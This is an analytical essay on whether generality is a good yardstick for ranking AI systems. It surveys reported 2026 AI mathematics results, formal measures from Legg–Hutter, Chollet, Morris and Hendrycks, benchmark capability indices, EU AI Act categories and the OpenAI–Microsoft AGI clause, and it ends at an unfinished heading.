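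In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that researchers had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. It calls the system an "internal frontier model", but doesn't say whether it is general-purpose or built for mathematics.

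One of the October results was a faster way to multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n grids, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Over several decades, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by less than five. In November, the model proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, places this proof in the same collection as the October results. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, says only that OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model.

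In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It found a space that can be reshaped continuously, but not smoothly, into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the Lean checker accepted the central theorem. As with the matrix result, OpenAI has not said whether the model was built for mathematics.

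In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, using an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The article doesn't mention whether that version had extra mathematical training. The work took about six weeks. Alpöge chose directions for the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and increasingly took over, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in it.

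| Result | Model | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's distance conjecture (May) | Internal OpenAI language model | Yes |
| Ten results (August) | Internal version of Astra | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Internal OpenAI model | Not disclosed |
| Matrix multiplication (October and November) | Internal OpenAI model | Not disclosed |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Internal version of Claude | Claude is, but any extra mathematical training is undisclosed |
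| Smooth Poincaré conjecture (December) | Internal OpenAI model | Not disclosed |

The undisclosed models were probably general too. In October, OpenAI was working towards releasing the model behind that month's results, and it tests its internal frontier models on other sciences as well as mathematics. Pachocki says his priority is automating AI research, not mathematics. The models could still have had a large amount of extra training in mathematics, which would make them more like o1-ioi than o3.

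### Searching for a better score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is more limited than these models. It uses a general language model to write programs, runs them, and keeps those that score best. It works only where people can write software that scores each attempt.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, so the main advantage was the ability to work on so many problems at once.

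AlphaEvolve also worked on matrix multiplication. In 2025, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard shortcut needs. When either method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, the number of multiplications grows as the matrix width raised to a power, about 2.81 for the standard shortcut and 2.79 for AlphaEvolve's method. Mathematicians had already found methods with a power of about 2.37, so the discovery was useful for small matrices but did not affect the general question of how low the power can go.

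OpenAI's result differs because it required a proof that no method can ever beat 9/4. Scores are enough to show that one method is better than another, but this proof needs an argument about all possible methods. That may be why models that can reason about anything in mathematics did so well on these problems. However, AlphaEvolve's result is more than a year older and was obtained with older language models.

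### A market of specialists

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) can look like evidence that specialists beat generalists in a market. In the study, AI agents with different roles, such as planner and executor, bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner of each auction pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and an agent whose step earns a reward keeps it.

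Suppose a planner bids 2 and takes the first step, and an executor then bids 3 and finishes the task for a reward of 5. The planner pays 2 to the organisers and receives 3 from the executor, so it gains 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 5, so it gains 2. If the executor fails, it loses 3, while the planner still gains 1. Agents that keep losing money go bankrupt, and the system replaces them with new ones. It also makes modified copies of successful agents.

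On questions about company finances, the market, whose agents could each use only one tool, at first scored 45%, the same as a single agent with all the tools. After 30 practice tasks, the market reached 60%. A rival system that also improved with experience reached 50%.

In mathematics, a market of agents using the small language model Llama-3.1-8B did worse on average than the same model working alone, scoring 43.9% against 51.9%. The market's best run scored 57.0%.

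In all these experiments, the "specialists" were copies of one general model with different instructions. They competed with each other for the right to act, not with the generalist, which worked separately. So the study shows that dividing the work can help a general model, at least after practice. It can't show that specialised models would drive general ones out of a real market, where companies would also have to pay for training and win customers.

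The same study makes one real comparison between a specialised method and a general model. The task was to arrange calculations on a chip so that they use little time and energy. DOSA, a method designed for this task, scored 80.2, where lower is better. A single agent using the general model Gemma scored 43.1, and a market of Gemma agents scored 39.3. The single agent's lead over DOSA was therefore much larger than the market's lead over the single agent.

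### Unequal budgets and borrowed tools

Differences in computing budget can easily determine the result of these comparisons. Suppose one model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts and another on 50%. If the weaker model gets 50 independent attempts and needs only one success, its chance of solving the problem is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. It will look much better than the stronger model if that model gets a single attempt, with a 50% chance of success.

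The score of OpenAI's olympiad specialist depended heavily on the number of attempts. It scored 213 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem and 362, just enough for gold, with 10,000. It had already written good programs, but its software hadn't selected them. Budgets also varied among the mathematical results of 2026, where the Navier–Stokes proof cost thousands of times as much as each of the ten August results. A specialised prover with millions of dollars of computing time might have achieved much more than AlphaProof did.

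Specialised tools also make the comparison harder. A general model that uses search software built for a contest to win it is partly a specialised system, and so is one that uses Lean to find mistakes in its proofs. If a general model answers a question about a protein by running AlphaFold, the accuracy of the predicted shape comes from AlphaFold. The general model chooses the tool and interprets the result, which may still be very useful to someone who doesn't know how to use AlphaFold.

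The successes of specialists such as o1-ioi and Nano also count in favour of general models, because most of the specialists' knowledge came from general training. A fair experiment would start with one general model and give two copies the same amount of further training, one on a single task and the other on many, then test both with the same tools and number of attempts. NVIDIA's comparison of a specialised copy with the original model comes close, but only the copy had extra training.

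### Which tasks favour which kind

Specialised systems do best when the task stays the same, success can be measured, and there is plenty of relevant data. Predicting protein shapes and forecasting the weather both meet these conditions. Specialised systems also make sense when a task comes up so often that a small model's low running costs make up for the cost of training it.

General models have the advantage when every problem is different. Nobody would train a separate system for each of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model, especially since it isn't obvious in advance which area of mathematics will solve each one. General models also improve quickly, so a company that specialises one may find that the next general model does the job better, as happened with o1-ioi. The company can then specialise the new model.

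No benefit of AI so far has clearly required a general system. AlphaFold and GraphCast are both specialised. The mathematical results are the best candidates for an exception, but they required breadth within one subject, and no laboratory has reported that a mathematics-only model failed when given the same resources. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. If so, the models responsible may be less general than their range of products suggests.

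Proving the Riemann hypothesis may not have required AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If the draft is correct, a general model was useful, and much faster than most people expected, but a person could also have proved the hypothesis without one.

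## Ranking systems by generality: how it is done and why

Even if no benefit strictly requires a general system, generality may still be a good way to rank AI systems. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give one reason in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had done a lot of work on it, a difference that a score for chess skill doesn't measure.

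Breadth also matters to anyone preparing for what a system might do, since nobody can list all the uses and misuses of a general model. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, argue that shared levels of performance and generality would help people compare models, assess risks and write clear rules. They hope such levels will help discussions of AI as the standard levels of driving automation helped discussions of self-driving cars.

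### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter's measure has the widest scope. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
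- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight, which halves with every additional bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

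Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns little reward outside chess, and chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. They are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

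Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because there is no general method for finding K(μ). Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no method can always distinguish them from programs that will eventually produce the right description.

Legg and Hutter accept this, since they meant to define intelligence, not to provide a practical test. Four years later, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presented a prototype test that uses a sample of environments. The paper describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true score as computation continues, but nobody can tell how close they are.

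### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so skill alone does not count. He judges a system over a range of tasks and adjusts for its priors (what it knew before it started learning a task), its experience (the practice or data it then received) and the difficulty of generalising (how much the test differs from that practice).

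In simplified form, a system that reaches the required level of skill on a task earns

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full measure gives more weight to more valuable tasks and averages the results over the whole range of tasks. Suppose two systems learn to play a new game equally well, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both have priors of 1, but the first needs 2 units of experience and the second needs 11. The first scores 0.6 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (1 + 11) = 0.05, so the first is four times as efficient. If the practice had already covered everything on the test, the difficulty and both scores would be zero.

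Chollet controls for priors and experience because developers can otherwise use them to raise a system's skill. With unlimited data, developers could make a system that does any number of tasks well but can hardly cope with anything new.

Any score for learning speed depends on which tasks are included. Chollet thinks the fairest comparison for general AI is with people who start with similar knowledge, on tasks that people can do. A language model's starting knowledge is hard to determine when its training covered a large part of the web. The ARC-AGI-3 games partly avoid this problem because they are new to every player.

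### A grid of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, chose something easier to apply. Their Google DeepMind scale, "Levels of AGI", grades performance and separately marks each system as narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table shows where they placed some well-known systems in September 2023.

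| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
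| 4: Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's level is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Suppose a model is in the top 10% of skilled adults on 40 tasks out of 100, at about the median on another 30, and no better than an unskilled person on the rest. It is at least competent on 70 tasks but expert on only 40, so its level is "competent". Chatbots in 2023 could write short essays and simple programs competently, but they were weaker at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right.

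Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so they would compare a model's English writing with that of fluent, literate adults. They judge what a system can do, not how it does it or whether anyone has put it to use. If they required a system to have replaced workers, for example, a law against using it would make it look less capable.

They call the placements approximate because an exact rating would require a standard set of tasks. The leading models of late 2026 would almost certainly rank higher than the chatbots in the table, since they do expert work in programming and mathematics. How much higher depends on the tasks chosen, because a model's level can fall if the set includes more of the tasks it does poorly.

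Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make finer distinctions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rating the generality of AI agents in five degrees, from narrow agents that do one kind of task to general-purpose ones. They also rate autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of an agent's goals, and profile AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5 and a version of Claude that can use tools.

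A profile does not have to rank a self-driving car above or below a chatbot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want these gradations because rules that treat very different agents alike can create unnecessary barriers for some and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. They make this point about autonomy, but it applies to generality too. Tests strict enough for an agent that can do almost any office job would needlessly burden one that only books meeting rooms.

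### Ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems across ten domains and combines the results into a single percentage, with 100% meaning AGI. The domains are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of research on how people's results in different tests are related. One standard list has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

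Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

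Each domain has smaller parts. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each. GPT-4 got two points for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability. To test long-term memory, an examiner might ask a system what happened in a film it saw the previous weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, partly because companies can train models on questions they have seen.

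Weighting the domains equally emphasizes breadth. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis gets no more points in that domain than GPT-5. To raise its score, it would have to improve at something else, such as remembering a conversation from the previous day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, describes the structure as stronger because psychologists chose it beforehand. A developer can't pass by picking the domains in which its system does well. But the paper also notes that covering many domains is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions.

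Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%, and doubling the weight of mathematics would raise it to 61%. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the scores, because an ordinary average lets strong domains make up for weak ones.

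The models of 2026 have no official scores. In August, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues' project still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A score for GPT-6 Astra would depend partly on whether the examiner counted outside help with memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and search tools as ways to work around a poor memory, and don't accept them as a substitute for a good one. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results already depend heavily on software outside the model, so an examiner who ignored that software could give Astra a much lower memory score than its users would expect.

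### A chess program and an all-rounder

Two measures of general ability can rank the same systems in opposite orders. On Morris and colleagues' performance scale, a chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else is at level 5, while an all-rounder that is about as good as an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks is at level 1.

To compare them by universal intelligence, suppose there are only four environments, with invented complexities and rewards.

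| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Chess program's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Number patterns | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Small maze | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.13** |

The all-rounder now scores about 135 times as much as the chess program. The gap would be larger with realistic numbers, because describing chess takes far more than ten bits. The all-rounder would also score higher on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, because chess isn't one of the test's domains.

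The result depends on how much each environment counts. If chess made up half the total weight, the chess program would win by 0.5 to 0.3. Morris and colleagues avoid choosing between the two systems by putting them in separate columns. Someone who wants a single ranking from their grid has to decide whether the level or the column matters more.

### One number for many tests

These disagreements would matter less if systems that are good at one thing were usually good at everything else. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. AI models show a similar pattern.

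Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide the best evidence. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. Most models had taken only a few of the tests. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for its slope. They then assumed that

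score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a percentage between 0 and 100. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. For example, if a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 33% for GPT-4o, which has a capability of 1.77, and 88% for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65.

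Ho and colleagues compared the predictions with the real scores. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. This is impressive for one number per model, but it is partly a test of fit, because they had estimated the capabilities from the same scores.

In a harder test, Ho and colleagues used capability to predict models' "time horizons", which other researchers had measured for some models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They estimated the relationship from about 60% of these models and used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. So a number based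 on many tests usually predicted performance on long tasks better than a single test did.

Some models still have particular strengths. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, as did Gemini models on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that different companies concentrate on different skills. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose it because it was the simplest thing to try.

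The single number is most useful for comparing models of different generations. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so their scores can differ by up to 66 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 3. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, so their scores on the same benchmark can differ by at most about 15 points. A company choosing between two current models may therefore learn more from tests of the particular job than from their overall rank.

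It is also unclear why the scores rise together. A general ability might help with every test, as many psychologists believe one does in people. But developers have also given each new generation of systems more computing power, data and practice at many tasks, which would raise all the scores even if the skills were largely unrelated. The number is useful for prediction under either explanation, but only the first would show that generality is a single property.

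The study also can't show how to rank specialist systems such as AlphaFold. Ho and colleagues included only models with results on more than three of the benchmarks, so their scale compares systems that are already broad and excludes any that do only one task.

People nevertheless use the method to follow progress. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies it to new models on a scale where GPT-5 has 150 points. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, has 161.7 points, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, has 162.5. Both score well above GPT-5, but their margins of error overlap almost completely, so the index doesn't show which of them is better.

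AI companies are also considering single measures as a safety tool. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that each lab adopt limits based on "pretraining loss" and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss means a more capable model. A lab would not go past a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models.

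Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

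### General-purpose AI in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes generality a legal category. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The developer must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

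The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, so the European Commission adopted a rule of thumb in its 2025 guidelines. A model normally belongs to the category if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that exceeds this amount but can only transcribe speech is still too narrow.

The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers must also test these models for dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act thus uses breadth to decide which models count as general-purpose, but mainly computing power to decide which of them need the most supervision.

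A separate part of the Act classifies systems by their use. Software that screens job applications or decides who gets a loan is "high-risk", however simple it is. Before selling it, the developer has to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements. Critics complain that the Act therefore burdens some specialised systems more than general ones. A small firm that sells CV-sorting software has to do more, in several respects, than the developer of a far more capable chatbot trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

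The complaint is accurate for those two developers, but it doesn't show that general AI gets an unfair advantage in hiring. A company that turns the chatbot into a CV-sorting product also takes on the high-risk duties. The Act also exempts some systems that only do a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. The extra burden comes from using AI in a sensitive area, where a mistake can deprive someone of a job, not from being specialised.

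### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Much more money once depended on the definition of AGI in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. OpenAI would gain from announcing AGI early, and Microsoft from denying it.

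The companies first dealt with this by using profit as the measure instead of breadth. According to documents reported in December 2024, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than generality, but it is a poor substitute, as Google's advertising software showed.

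In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared it had achieved AGI, an independent expert panel would have to confirm it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

The current terms date from 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this wording that the clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. The terms now depend on dates and a payment cap, so neither company has to prove to the other that a system is or is not general.

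## Objections to generality as the yardstick

A contract doesn't need to define AGI, but researchers who rank AI systems by breadth still have to decide how many things each system can do.

### Counting tasks

A system's rank can change depending on whether we label the same task "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next fragment of text". El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that if "social media" is the right kind of label, some very simple programs are more general than a language model. One of their examples is the JSON serialiser, which turns data into text that other programs can read. Almost every kind of website and app uses one.

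The table shows how the ranking can change, using invented counts and a serialiser that can also turn the text back into data.

| What counts as a task | Language model | JSON serialiser | More general |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field where people use it ("social media") | 200 | 1,000 | Serialiser |
| A service it provides ("translation") | 50 | 2 | Language model |
| A basic operation ("predicting the next fragment of text") | 1 | 2 | Serialiser |

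Weighting tasks by money would also oddly rank BlackRock's investment software Aladdin, which managed $21.6 trillion in 2020, above every language model. Job descriptions are also unreliable as lists of tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite research showing that workers regularly do more than their prescribed tasks and often can't state the rules they follow.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to measure generality by counting the functions that a system offers to outside users. But a language model may offer only one function, which accepts any text, and people can use it to get a poem or a tax calculation. A strict count would make it one of the most specialised systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some functions are more general than others, so their measure still needs a way to compare generality.

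If one system can do everything another can and more, it never ranks lower, whatever the method of counting. Successive models from one company often roughly meet this condition, but it doesn't help compare a language model with a serialiser.

Legg and Hutter's universal measure has the same problem, even though it includes every computable environment, because each environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest description, which varies with the programming language. Suppose a language has a one-bit command for chess, and every other program becomes one bit longer to make room for it. In the earlier example with four environments, the chess program's score rises from 0.001 to 0.5, while the all-rounder's score rises only from 0.13 to 0.22, which puts it in second place.

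Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any strategy a computer could follow, some choice of language gives that strategy a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also proved that another choice gives AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, a score close to the minimum.

One could rule out contrived languages, such as one with a special command for chess, for example by requiring that short programs can translate between the chosen language and some reference language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that somebody then has to choose the reference language. Even a modest difference between two sensible languages can matter, because ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the score also depends almost completely on environments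 with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex.

### When the measures disagree

Agreeing on the tests may not be enough to produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on a test covering 57 school and university subjects. In formal logic, three models ranked in a different order on each of three measures.

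| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness of answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Choosing the winner of each pair by a majority of measures therefore produces a cycle, with no overall best model. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

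Averaging each model's ranks avoids circular rankings, but it can make the order of two models depend on a third. In world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked third among 15 models. When the researchers added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus and pushed it down a place for speed, but it was slower than GPT-3.5, whose speed rank did not change. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 subjects.

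These numbers make rankings look worse than they usually are, because the researchers looked for awkward cases and used measures that naturally conflict. For example, a model that thinks for longer is often more accurate but slower. Scores on tests of ability mostly rise together, as Ho and colleagues found, so they should conflict less often.

Gordienko and colleagues also identify conditions under which a majority vote always works. One is that the models can be arranged in a line so that, on every measure, models rank lower the further they are on either side of that measure's top model. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, or about 41%. Anyone publishing a ranking can run the same check first.

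### Three requirements for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues think existing definitions of AGI fail for more basic reasons. In their view, a definition must be feasible, meaning a system could meet it in theory; consistent, meaning any system that meets it really is general; and assessable, meaning there is a clear way to measure progress. The table summarises their verdicts.

| Source of the definition | What AGI or intelligence means | Failure | Their reason |
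|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | Not consistent | Human thinking isn't general |
| Demis Hassabis | Doing almost any cognitive task humans can | Not consistent | Leaves out physical and non-human tasks |
| François Chollet | Learning skills efficiently | Not consistent | Chollet calls human thinking general only "in a limited sense" |
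| Morris and colleagues | Doing a wide range of tasks at human level or better | Not feasible | Finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Finite resources |
| OpenAI | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent; not assessable | Covers only some tasks; needs an ever-growing set of tests |

OpenAI's definition is listed with two failures because it appears twice in the original table, once under Morris and colleagues' name. Goldfeder and colleagues give only one reason for each entry, though they note that some definitions fail in several ways.

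The charge of inconsistency is mostly about terminology. If Hendrycks and colleagues called their goal "human-range AI" instead of AGI, the charge would no longer apply, but GPT-5 would still score 57% and the models would still rank in the same order.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define a field's goal. If researchers believe that humans are general, they may aim only to imitate humans and overlook useful things that no human can do. This is a real drawback of the human standard, but replacing the word "general" wouldn't remove it, because the objection is about which tasks deserve credit.

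It is reasonable to require that a goal be achievable, but a yardstick can be useful even if nothing can reach the top of it. Engineers rank engines by the share of heat they turn into work, though no engine can convert all of it. Legg and Hutter's measure could likewise rank agents even if none can get a perfect score. The verdict on Morris and colleagues is harder to understand, since they ask for a wide range of tasks, not an infinite one. They also count learning new skills as part of generality, although Goldfeder and colleagues criticise them for emphasising performance over adaptation.

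The demand for an assessable definition is the most useful of the three. Nobody can test a system on all economically valuable work, and the list of jobs keeps changing. But by testing a system on 100 tasks drawn at random from a fixed register of occupations, testers could estimate the share of tasks it can do to within about ten percentage points. They would still have to agree on the register, but Goldfeder and colleagues' own measure, speed of learning, also depends on a list of tasks.

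### Whose idea of intelligence?

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no yardstick for intelligence is neutral, citing value judgements in well-known definitions of AGI. Some of these judgements are about money, as in a proposed test that requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Others are about which weaknesses matter. In 2023, two prominent researchers wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. They did not explain why arithmetic and factual accuracy were less important than translation or programming.

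Most definitions of intelligence measure how well a system achieves its goals, but not whether the goals are good. By that standard, a machine that covers the world in paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Another standard might give a system credit for recognising that a goal isn't worth pursuing. People who want completely obedient machines may not want that ability, so they would rank the same systems differently.

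Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question the habit of testing one person or one model alone. Companies, scientific communities and societies solve problems that none of their members could solve alone. The researchers cite a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal, where women were the main users of the forests. Rules such as one member per household kept many women out, which made the groups less fair and less efficient. Testing each member's intelligence would not have revealed this problem.

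The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose model A solves 60 problems out of 100 and model B solves 50. Four copies of A working together still solve 60, because they all make the same mistakes, while four copies of B correct each other and solve 75. Which model is better depends on whether someone uses one copy or a team.

Ranking AI systems by generality involves a value judgement, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Doctors make a value judgement when they call someone's blood pressure too high, and the reading still helps them predict strokes. Every other yardstick for AI also involves a choice about what matters, so this objection is no reason to prefer any of them to generality.

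The objection does count against using one scale for everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the same scale would be best for all the purposes Morris and colleagues have in mind, such as comparing models and assessing risks. Morris and colleagues drew inspiration from the levels of driving automation, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that critics say those levels favour a single future for transport, in which cars drive themselves.

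Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard value judgements as a flaw, but they want researchers to state them openly and give the people affected a say, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly open about the choices behind their test, and they note that their examples are specific to English. But openness may not help people who lack the technical knowledge to see how a different choice would serve them better.

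### One goal for a whole field

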